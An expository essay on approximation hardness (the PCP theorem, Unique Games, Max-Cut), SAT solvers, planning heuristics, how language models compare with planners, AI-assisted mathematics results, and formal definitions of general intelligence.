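They proved an average-case form of that link, which lets an algorithm fail on a small fraction of strings. For the worst-case form, they found an obstacle like the one Baker, Gill and Solovay found for P versus NP. If every computer had a certain question-answering device, the standard version would be easy but the mild version would still be hard.

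## How much is gained by accepting an answer that is not the best?

Suppose we change the goal of the number puzzle from a total of exactly 200 to the largest total that doesn't exceed 200. Going through the numbers from largest to smallest and taking each one that still fits gave 195, which is 97.5% of the best possible total. Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search allows this kind of answer, since a plan may score well without being the best.

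An algorithm's approximation ratio is the fraction of the best possible score that it reaches on its worst input. For the method above, the ratio is about a half. Given 101, 100 and 100, it would take the 101 and stop, although the other two add up to 200. A more careful method can guarantee 99%, or any other fixed percentage below 100, in polynomial time, by rounding the numbers so that a table of their possible totals stays small. But for the largest group of mutual friends on Facebook, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a group even 1% as large as the largest, unless P = NP. Both problems are NP-hard, so we can't tell from NP-hardness alone how much we gain by accepting less than the best.

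### The travelling salesman problem

In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues proved that they had found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip. In 2025 William Cook and colleagues did the same for a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world that is about 7.5 million kilometres long and within 0.05% of optimal.

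We can know this without knowing the shortest tour by relaxing the problem, which means dropping some constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. For example, we might let a tour use half of one road and half of another. The best relaxed tour can't be longer than the shortest real one, so its length is a lower bound on the shortest tour's length. Helsgaun's tour exceeds such a bound by less than 0.05%, so it is at most about 3,800 kilometres longer than the shortest tour.

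That figure holds for one map. A guarantee for every map depends on the distances. If going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third, a simple method always finds a tour at most twice as long as the shortest. The method finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, follows every road in both directions, and skips cities already visited. The network is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg from the tour leaves a network that connects all the cities. In 1976 Nicos Christofides reduced the factor from 2 to 1.5. For points on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time methods can come within any fixed percentage of optimal.

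If the distances can be arbitrary, no such guarantee is possible unless P = NP. Deciding whether a traveller can visit $n$ cities once each and return home using only direct flights is NP-complete. Suppose the distance between two cities is 1 if a direct flight exists and $1{,}000n$ if not. If the trip is possible, the shortest tour has length $n$. Otherwise, every tour is longer than $1{,}000n$. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 would therefore reveal whether the trip is possible. The same argument works with a million in place of 1,000.

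### The PCP theorem

In the flight problem, we could choose distances that made every wrong answer terrible. This is harder to do in maximum 3-SAT, where the goal is to satisfy as many clauses of a formula as possible.

The Cook–Levin formula doesn't help. If the checker rejects every plan, no setting of the variables satisfies the whole formula. But we can still choose any plan, fill in the table with an accurate record of the checker rejecting it, and satisfy every clause except the one that requires the checker to accept. With a million clauses, this useless answer satisfies 99.9999% of them.

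The PCP theorem, which several researchers proved in the early 1990s, removes this loophole. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Rewrite a proposed solution as a longer string of bits, with so much redundancy that any mistake affects a large part of the string.
2. Check the string by reading a few bits at random positions. The number of bits read stays the same however long the string is. The string for a correct solution always passes. If no solution exists, every string fails with at least some fixed probability, such as one half.
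3. Write out every test that the random choices could produce, and turn each one into a few clauses. There are only polynomially many tests.
4. Count the broken clauses. If no solution exists, at least half the tests fail whatever the bits are, and each failed test breaks at least one clause. With ten clauses per test, at least 5% of the clauses are broken.

A polynomial-time method that always satisfied more than 95% of the largest possible number of clauses could then be used to determine whether the original problem had a solution, so P would equal NP. The 95% figure is only an illustration, but the theorem guarantees that some fixed percentage below 100% works.

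### Håstad's 7/8

If every clause in a formula has three variables, a random setting satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. We can guarantee at least that fraction by setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher average. Johan Håstad proved that 7/8 is the exact threshold, because guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction of the maximum is NP-hard.

Håstad's tests read only three bits and check whether their sum is odd or even, so each test is an equation such as "$x + y + z$ is even". Choosing the bits at random satisfies half of these equations on average. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from systems in which barely more than half can.

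We can replace each equation with four clauses, one to rule out each of the four combinations that violate it. If the equation holds, so do all four clauses. If it fails, exactly three of them hold. When only about half of the equations can hold, the fraction of clauses that can hold is therefore about

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac78.$$

*No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Håstad's result also covers formulas in which some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Even if we know that such a setting exists, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to satisfy 88% of the clauses unless P = NP.

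### Maximum cut

For other problems, a clever method does much better than guessing. Suppose a manager wants to divide her staff into two shifts so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are separated. This is the maximum cut problem, or Max-Cut. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method that guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum:

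1. Give each person an arrow of length 1, pointing in any direction in a space with many dimensions. An actual division into shifts would allow only two opposite directions, so this is a relaxation.
2. Score each quarrelling pair by $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their arrows. Opposite arrows score 1 and identical ones score 0. A technique called semidefinite programming finds the arrows with the highest total score, to any precision we need, in polynomial time. That total is at least as high as the best real division's.
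3. Slice through the centre of the space at random, and put the people whose arrows lie on one side of the slice on the same shift.

The slice separates two arrows with probability $\theta/\pi$, with the angle in radians. The ratio comes from comparing this probability with the pair's relaxed score at the worst possible angle:

$$\min_{0 < \theta \le \pi} \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2} \approx 0.8786.$$

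The worst angle is about 134 degrees, where a pair scores 0.845 but the slice separates it with probability only 0.742.

For example, suppose five people sit in a ring and each quarrels with both neighbours. No division separates more than four of the five quarrelling pairs. The best arrows put neighbours 144 degrees apart, for a total score of about 4.52. A random slice separates each pair with probability 144/180, or 0.8, so it separates four pairs on average. Since four is the maximum, every slice gives a best possible division. But the relaxation overestimates the maximum by about 13%, so its score alone doesn't prove that four is the best.

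Until recently, nobody could prove that 0.878 was the limit. Theorists had shown only that guaranteeing a ratio above 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard, which they did by replacing Håstad's equations with small networks, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) reports. For division into three groups, *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut* (Ni, 2026) proves that guaranteeing a ratio above 27/29, or about 0.931, is NP-hard. It also proves that no such replacement can give a stronger result if the analysis uses only the statement of Håstad's theorem. The best algorithm for three groups guarantees about 0.836.

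### The Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a different starting point. In a unique game, we choose a colour for each point in a network. Each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If the colours are numbers, a rule might be "$x - y$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5". The differences $x - y$, $y - z$ and $z - x$ can't all satisfy this rule, because they add up to 0 while their remainders add up to 3, which is not a multiple of 5.

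If all the rules can hold together, the game is easy. We choose a colour for one point, work out the colours that the rules force on the others, and try another colour if we reach a contradiction. Khot conjectured that the game becomes hard if a few rules must fail. He proposed that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the rules can hold from games in which less than 1% can, and that the same is true for any stricter percentages.

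In 2004 Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed how the conjecture would settle Max-Cut. Roughly, they replaced each point of a game with $k$ colours by a set of $2^k$ points, one for each string of $k$ bits, and linked strings that differ in about 84.5% of their bits. Dividing the strings according to a single bit cuts 84.5% of the links, and the position of that bit represents a colour. A division that depends only slightly on each bit, such as a majority vote, cuts at most about 74.2%. So if nearly all the rules can hold, a cut of about 84.5% exists, but if almost none can, every cut is close to 74.2% or below, because a better one could be used to choose colours that satisfy too many rules. The same two percentages occur at Goemans and Williamson's worst angle, and 0.742 divided by 0.845 is 0.878.

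OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. According to the abstract in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), for any fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2, a polynomial-time reduction turns 3-SAT formulas into unique games with a fixed set of colours. At least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the game's rules can hold if the formula has a solution, and at most a fraction $\delta$ can if it has none. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reports that the version for the proof checker Lean covers the full statement and also proves the PCP theorem and Håstad's theorem on equations from scratch. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called the main new device, a way of encoding colours, "alien craziness" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

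OpenAI also proved, without using unique games, that for Max-Cut it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed ratio above Goemans and Williamson's. Unless P = NP, their method therefore has the best guarantee for every network that a fast method can have. The method does better when nearly all the links can be cut. If the best division cuts 99% of all links, the method cuts at least about 93.6% of all links on average.

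The theorem also doesn't show that unique games of practical size are slow to solve. Xie points out that the number of colours and the exponent of the reduction's running time grow like a tower of powers as the permitted error shrinks, so a short formula can become an astronomically large game. The theorem is therefore consistent with an algorithm by Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer that solves nearly satisfiable unique games in much less than exponential time.

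### One method for every constraint problem

The largest consequence concerns a theorem that Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008. It covers every constraint satisfaction problem in which we give each variable a value from a fixed list and try to satisfy as many constraints as possible, where each constraint involves a limited number of variables. Max-Cut and maximum 3-SAT are examples.

Raghavendra used one relaxation for all of them. It gives each variable arrows, as in Max-Cut, and gives each constraint a set of probabilities for the values of its variables, which must agree with the angles between the arrows. He showed that a generic algorithm can turn the relaxed solution into a real one with a ratio as close as we like to the relaxation's worst overestimate. He also showed that any instance on which the relaxation overestimates the best score can be a building block in a hardness proof,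 much as the strings of bits were for Max-Cut. So by the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI has now proved, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP.

This hardness result therefore means that, on a broad class of problems, one process already matches the best guarantee any specialised polynomial-time method could achieve. How useful that guarantee is depends on the problem, as the results above and these figures from Ni, Brakensiek and colleagues show.

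| Problem | Ratio from random guessing | Best possible ratio if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Håstad's three-variable equations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum 3-SAT, three variables in every clause | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Division into two groups (Max-Cut) | 0.5 | 0.878 |
| Division into three groups | 0.667 | 0.836 |
| Maximum SAT, one or two variables per clause | 0.5 | 0.940 |
| Maximum SAT, clauses of any length | 0.5 | Between 0.797 and 0.874 |

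In the first two rows, the best possible guarantee is no better than guessing. In the last row, nobody knows the exact ratio, because Raghavendra's theorem equates it with a property of the relaxation but doesn't give its value. Brakensiek and colleagues recently showed that it is below 7/8. They also call the generic algorithm "far from practical", since it tries a huge family of ways to turn arrows into values.

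### When every constraint must hold

Raghavendra's theorem is about satisfying as many constraints as possible, but many plans fail if even one constraint is broken. For those plans, we can relax the goal in other ways, such as by allowing more colours on a map. Any flat map needs at most four colours, but colouring a general network is much harder. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) prove in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* that even if three colours are enough for a network, finding a valid colouring with any fixed number of colours, such as a million, is NP-hard.

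We could also accept a plan that uses more resources than necessary. Suppose the manager wants to send as few people as possible on a mediation course, while ensuring that every quarrelling pair includes someone who has taken it. She can pick any pair with no one on the course, send both people, and repeat until no such pairs remain. The pairs she picks don't overlap, and any plan must send at least one person from each, so she sends at most twice as many people as necessary. OpenAI proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

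But a factor of two may be worth little if she scores the plan by how many people stay at work. Suppose she has 1,000 staff and needs to send only 490 of them, leaving 510 at work. Her method might send 980 and leave 20. The course would be twice the smallest possible size, but the number left at work would be less than 4% of what it could have been.

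## How far do real solvers and AI systems get?

Håstad's 7/8 limit applies to the worst formulas, but engineers who check chips and software for faults routinely use solvers that satisfy every clause of a huge formula or prove that no solution exists. Li, Chung and colleagues report in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) that modern solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses.

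### How a SAT solver works

Most of these solvers use a method from the 1990s called conflict-driven clause learning. It repeats four steps:

1. Guess a value for one variable.
2. Work out what follows. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the last one must be true, and this may force further values in other clauses.
3. If every alternative in some clause is false, trace the conflict back to its causes and add a new clause that rules them out.
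4. Cancel guesses until the new clause forces a value, then carry on from there.

We can try this on a map of Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Portugal. The first four countries can't be coloured with only three colours. Suppose the solver first guesses that Belgium is red, so France, Germany and Luxembourg are not. Next it guesses that Portugal is red, so Spain is not. Then it guesses that Germany is green. France and Luxembourg now can't be red or green, so both must be blue, but they share a border.

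The solver traces this conflict to its cause. France and Luxembourg both had to be blue because Germany was green and neither was red. So the solver learns a clause: "Germany is not green, or France is red, or Luxembourg is red." The clause follows from the original rules, so it remains true whatever the solver guesses later.

Portugal has nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver cancels its guesses about Germany and Portugal and keeps only "Belgium is red". Together with the new clause, that guess implies that Germany is not green. Germany must then be blue, so France and Luxembourg must both be green, which is another conflict. Belgium's colour is the only guess left, so the solver learns that Belgium is not red. After a few more conflicts it has also ruled out green and blue for Belgium, which proves that no colouring exists.

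A solver that backtracked without learning would return to its latest guess, try green for Portugal, and run into the same two conflicts. If it had coloured ten islands instead of Portugal, it could run into those conflicts for each of the $3^{10}$, or 59,049, ways of colouring the islands.

Clause learning has a limit that does not depend on whether P = NP. Every learned clause follows from earlier ones by a rule called resolution, which combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to give "B or C". To prove that a formula has no solution, the solver therefore needs at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that these proofs can be exponentially long even for very simple formulas. His example was a formula stating that $n + 1$ pigeons can fit into $n$ holes without sharing. Counting is enough to refute this, but a solver that relies on clause learning alone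 takes exponential time, however well it guesses.

### Why industrial formulas are easier

Planning problems also produce large formulas that solvers can handle. To translate a planning problem into a formula, we fix the number of steps and give each step its own row of variables, much as in the Cook–Levin table. If the formula has no solution, we allow more steps and try again. These formulas can have millions of variables and clauses, as Gwern notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Jussi Rintanen's planner has solved some with over a million variables and 100 million clauses. The translation is useful only when a fairly short plan exists. The Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs, for example, would need more than $10^{19}$ rows.

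Nobody has fully explained why solvers do so well on industrial formulas. One idea is that these formulas have small backdoors, which are sets of variables that make the rest of the formula easy to solve once they are set. With a backdoor of 20 variables, a solver would try at most about a million settings, even if the formula had a million variables. But Li and colleagues point out that industrial formulas can have large backdoors as well as small ones, and they say every other measure that theorists can use to prove a limit on running time has a similar problem. Either industrial formulas often lack favourable values of the measure, or the measure predicts running times poorly.

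Other measures predict a formula's difficulty better, but less can be proved from them. In many formulas, the variables fall into communities, which are groups whose members mostly share clauses with one another. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports very clear communities in industrial formulas and none in random ones. Yet *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT is still NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. Communities alone can't make a formula easy. If we write out a hundred copies of a hard formula, each with its own variables, the combined formula has a hundred completely separate communities, but it has a solution only if the original does.

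Li and colleagues looked for communities within communities. They guessed that people build chips and programs out of parts that contain smaller parts, and that the formulas inherit this structure. In tests on 10,869 formulas, measures of the nested structure were enough to sort formulas into categories, such as verification, cryptography and random, with about 99% accuracy. The measures also accounted for 83% of the variation in solving time. This is good evidence that structure matters, but it doesn't give a bound on how long a solver will take. Formulas that come from human designs can also be hard. The cryptographic examples included inverting SHA-256, which people designed to be hard to invert.

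### Making heuristics by relaxing the problem

A SAT solver needs no knowledge of the subject, but many other search methods depend on a heuristic to choose where to look first. Heuristics are often specialised. For example, distance to the destination helps a driver but doesn't help settle a quarrel between neighbours. General search therefore needs a general way of making heuristics. Wentworth's main example was problem relaxation, which means solving a version of the problem with some constraints removed and using that solution to guide the full search.

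Suppose a robot on a large tiled floor has to reach a tile six steps east. It can move one tile at a time north, south, east or west. A wall covers the tile three steps east of the start and the tiles directly north and south of it, so the shortest route takes ten steps.

If we ignore the wall, the remaining distance from any tile is the number of steps needed east or west plus the number needed north or south. A* scores each tile by adding this estimate to the number of steps taken to reach the tile. It always continues from the tile with the lowest score, and this version breaks ties by choosing the tile that took the most steps to reach.

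| Score | Tiles that A* examines | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The start and the two tiles between it and the wall | 3 |
| 8 | The tiles north and south of those three, and the tile west of the start | 7 |
| 10 | A path around one end of the wall | 6 |

A* therefore examines 16 tiles before it reaches the goal. A search that spread evenly in all directions would first examine the 170 tiles less than ten steps from the start.

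The estimate can't be too high, because every route around the wall would still be allowed without the wall. So when A* reaches the goal in ten steps, every tile still waiting has a score of at least 10, and no route through any of them can be shorter. The relaxed tour of the travelling salesman gave a lower bound for the same reason. But how much time A* saves depends on the maze. If many dead ends point towards the goal, A* will explore nearly all of them.

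A computer can relax any STRIPS planning problem, without knowing what the problem is about, by deleting every effect that makes a condition false. Suppose a van is at a depot, a parcel is in town, and we want the parcel at the depot. A real plan has four actions: drive to town, load the parcel, drive back and unload it. In the relaxed problem, driving to town leaves the van in both places at once, so it doesn't need to drive back and three actions are enough.

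If preconditions only ever require things to be true, no action in the relaxed problem can do harm. A computer can keep applying every applicable action until the goal holds or nothing new becomes true, which takes polynomial time. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, so many planners use an estimate. One estimate, $h_{\text{add}}$, assigns 0 to any condition that already holds. For any other condition, it adds 1 to the sum of the values of an action's preconditions, using the action that achieves the condition with the lowest total. In our example, having the van in town has a value of 1, having the parcel in the van has a value of 2, and having the parcel at the depot has a value of 3.

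This estimate can be too high. With three parcels in town, it counts the drive to town three times and gives 9, although a real plan needs only 8 actions. A* is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest plan if it uses such an estimate, but the estimate is still a good guide to difficulty. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested it on small problems from three domains (a domain is a set of actions and conditions, such as those for stacking blocks). On average, the ranking of problems by $h_{\text{add}}$ had a correlation of 0.93 with their ranking by the length of the shortest plan. The correlation was 0.66 for a count of the objects in each problem, and 0.40 for a neural network that they built for the purpose and trained on other domains.

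### Language models against planners

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write out their reasoning as text and then give an answer, rather than following a fixed search algorithm. Early ones were very bad at formal planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) show that later ones are much better. They have since updated the study with newer models.

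One comparison of language models and planners used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated problems in each. Some problems were large, such as rearranging 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than a thousand steps. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. Any valid plan counted, however long, and a separate program checked every plan the models produced.

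In a second version of the test, they replaced all the names, such as "drive" and "truck", with random strings. This makes no difference to a planner, which never uses the meaning of a name.

| System | Solved out of 360 | Solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner, competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner, competition winner) | 227 | 227 |
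| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Results varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But Gemini solved only 16 of the problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34.

With the names disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the structure alone to identify a well-known puzzle such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a grid. It may then have drawn on examples from its training. That can't account for most of its score, because its total fell by seven problems both in the four domains it recognised and in the four it never did. Other models depend more on familiar words. Debnath and colleagues found that renaming every condition in Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain,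 cut one model's success rate from 67.5% to 40%.

The comparison also leaves out computing power and energy. Corrêa and colleagues note that the planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy. They tested only whether plans were valid, and they say planners are still well ahead at finding the shortest possible plan.

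In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) got a different result for shortest plans in one carefully designed setting. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems that required digging certain blocks out of separate towers and stacking them in order. LAMA and a version of A* both failed beyond about 25 of these blocks, while Gemini still found shortest plans with more than 100.

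The planners had only 60 seconds per problem here, compared with 30 minutes in the other test. These problems also have a simple solution method. Since no tower holds more than one wanted block, the shortest plan is to remove any blocks on top of the wanted ones, then build the new tower from the bottom up. A short program could write out this plan without searching. A general planner isn't given this method, so it has to search through the possible situations, while Gemini appears to have either worked out the method or memorized it.

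The recipe stops being optimal when each tower holds two wanted blocks. Gemini then solved about as many problems as before, around 58%, but its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. The share of problems it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. The 21% is hard to reconcile with Bohnet and colleagues' claim that Gemini's successful plans in the simpler version were always optimal.

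These results make sense in light of Levin's universal search, which beats trying every plan only when some program for the problem is both short and fast. Blocksworld has such a program, and a language model can find it or recall it from training. The model must then carry out the program without a mistake, which becomes harder as the problem grows. This would explain why language models do best in domains with repetitive action patterns, and why Gemini 3 Pro began to fail intermittently on larger problems instead of failing on every problem above a certain size.

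Weaker models start to fail on much smaller problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), every model's accuracy had fallen to 20% or lower at 30 blocks when it had to write the plan itself. The models did much better when they only had to translate a plain description of the problem into the formal language that planners use. The planner ran out of time on the larger problems even though the models had translated them correctly, so the test could only compare each translation with a correct one.

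### Short statements in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of broad search because a famous open problem can be specified very briefly, as the task of finding a proof or counterexample that a checker accepts.

The Jacobian conjecture was one such problem. It concerns polynomial maps, which compute each coordinate of a new point as a polynomial in the coordinates of the old one. According to the conjecture, if a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volumes, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

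We can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the map's Jacobian determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. A map in three dimensions that uses polynomials of degree up to five has 168 coefficients. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{80}$ maps to try.

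AI has made less difference to another problem whose answers are easy to check. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$. This one has the solution $x = 3$, $y = 5$, and the tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at $x = 129/100$, $y = 383/1000$. Repeating such constructions gives infinitely many solutions in fractions. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, and this curve has rank 1.

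Mathematicians compete to find curves of high rank. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record did not reach 29 until 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). This was faster progress than in the previous 18 years, but the searches still used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. If a search for a curve of rank 40 failed, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the search was too slow or no such curve exists.

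Single successes like the Jacobian counterexample don't show how often such searches work, but the large set of results OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 gives some idea. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

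According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. If we count only full solutions, its success rate was therefore about 6%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Only 78 results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

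One of the proofs concerns the limits of search itself. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. OpenAI's model, which solved hundreds of different problems, proved that no algorithm can do this for solutions in fractions either. The equations covered by this result include those for elliptic curves.

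### What the success rates measure

The 9% success rate applies to the problems OpenAI posed, which are far from a random sample of short statements. People had already failed to solve them, so the easy ones are missing. But people had also thought them worth writing down, so the sample excludes the countless short statements that nobody would find interesting and that may have no reasonable proof.

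Selection can greatly change the rate. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. In August, OpenAI had published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. In *OpenAI, updated*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) passed on a rumour that the number was about 500, which would make the rate 2%, but he didn't know how well placed his source was. The models and budgets may also have differed, so we can't read these figures as a trend.

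The rate also depends on the amount of computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful consumer service. If the attempts that produced no result also took three hours each, the 4,000 attempts used about 32 hours for every problem on which OpenAI reported progress. More computation might have solved more problems. One of the most important results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

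Gary Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that the October announcement revealed nothing about the procedure, the training or the failure rate, so nobody could tell whether the model's ability extends beyond mathematics. The figure of 4,000 provides some of the missing information about failures. He is right about the rest, since OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A proof is valid however the model found it, but without the procedure other people can't repeat the test or apply it to their own problems.

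Testing an AI system on problems its developer did not choose avoids some of these difficulties. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems under the name First Proof. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and presented its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Ten problems are too few for a precise success rate, but anyone can count the ones the model failed to solve.

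## What should a claim of generality require instead?

First Proof at least specified which problems OpenAI's model had to attempt, and outsiders chose them. Wentworth's requirement is that general-purpose search handle a broad range of problems in a realistic environment, but it doesn't specify the problems or who chooses them. Two people could test the same planner and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, if one gave it delivery rounds and an hour for each, while the other gave it 477 blocks to rearrange and a minute. To make the requirement testable, we have to specify the problems, who chooses them, and how much time the planner gets.

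### Naming the problems and the budget

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it is meaningless to call a system general without specifying four things. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI about as broadly capable as a person. The four things are a family of tasks, a distribution $\mu$ that gives the probability of each task $\tau$, a measure $\Pi$ that scores the system $A$ on a task, and a budget $B$ that limits computation, memory, examples, time and tool use. The system's expected performance is then

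$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right].$$

An average can conceal a minority of very bad results, so Majumdar also gives a version for the worst tail:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu,\delta}(A;B) = \sup\left\{\theta : \Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)<\theta\right]\le\delta\right\}.$$

The tail score is the highest score the system reaches on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the tasks. Suppose a planner in a shipping office scores 1 on 90 jobs out of 100 and 0.2 on the other ten. Its average is 0.92. Its tail score is 1 if the office can tolerate poor results on 10% of jobs, but 0.2 if the office can tolerate them on only 5%.

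Requiring a good average under every distribution, to avoid choosing one, brings back the worst-case requirement, because one of those distributions assigns all its probability to the task on which the system does worst.

Majumdar's full definition of AGI has nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires the system to reach a set score on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the tasks. Others require it to benefit from earlier tasks, handle combinations of tasks, and do better with tools than without them. Some of these are too strict. A system that got a perfect score without experience or tools could not improve, so it would fail two of the axioms.

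Majumdar also proves that a shift in the distribution can destroy the property. If the system fails on any task, we can make that task more common until the system no longer meets the breadth requirement. He overstates this result by calling the necessary shift "arbitrarily small", because his theorem covers only shifts larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose the office tolerates five failures in 100 jobs and the planner fails on one. If we replace four jobs it can do with four it can't, it still passes, but a fifth replacement makes it fail. A system's safety margin is therefore the number of failures we tolerate minus the number it has. His robustness theorem has a related mistake, because its proof works only if we tolerate no failures.

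The margin matters because a few new customers can bring a new kind of job. But once we have named the distribution, we can test a claim by sampling from it. In a sample of 300 jobs, we expect three failures from a planner that fails 1% of the time and 15 from one that fails 5% of the time. If we pass any planner with at most seven failures, we will misjudge either of these only about 2% of the time. Majumdar argues that no finite test can settle the claim for every distribution, but this is a serious problem only when the true failure rate is very close to the limit.

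### Averaging over every environment

Majumdar leaves the choice of distribution to whoever makes the claim. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed one distribution for everybody. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it with the formula

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu\in E} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, a rule for choosing each action based on everything the agent has seen so far. $E$ contains every computable environment in which the total reward can't exceed 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\nu$. The weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ comes from the universal distribution, so environments with short programs count most.

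This measure, called universal intelligence, doesn't depend on human abilities or on anyone's list of tests. The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to it, because it doesn't give all environments equal weight. But it puts no limit on the agent's computation, and the policy with the highest score, which Hutter named AIXI, is not computable.

If each step offers finitely many actions and observations, a finite table can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. Total reward is limited, so AIXI earns nearly all of its score within a finite number of steps, and the table can list AIXI's action for every possible history up to that point. Nobody could build this table, just as nobody could build the table that passes the Turing test. But it scores higher on universal intelligence than any system that anyone could build, so the measure doesn't show how well a system uses a feasible amount of computation.

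The choice of programming language, or reference machine, is also a problem. Switching languages changes $K(\nu)$ by at most a fixed amount, but a change of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$. We could design a language in which by far the shortest program describes an environment that rewards an agent for doing nothing. An agent that never acts would then score close to the maximum. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable policy, there is a language that gives it a score close to the maximum. The definition therefore still requires someone to choose which environments matter by picking a language.

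### The best program for a given machine

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that includes the budget from the start. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better on average in the chosen environments. In symbols, it is

$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell\in L_M} V(\ell, M, E, U),$$

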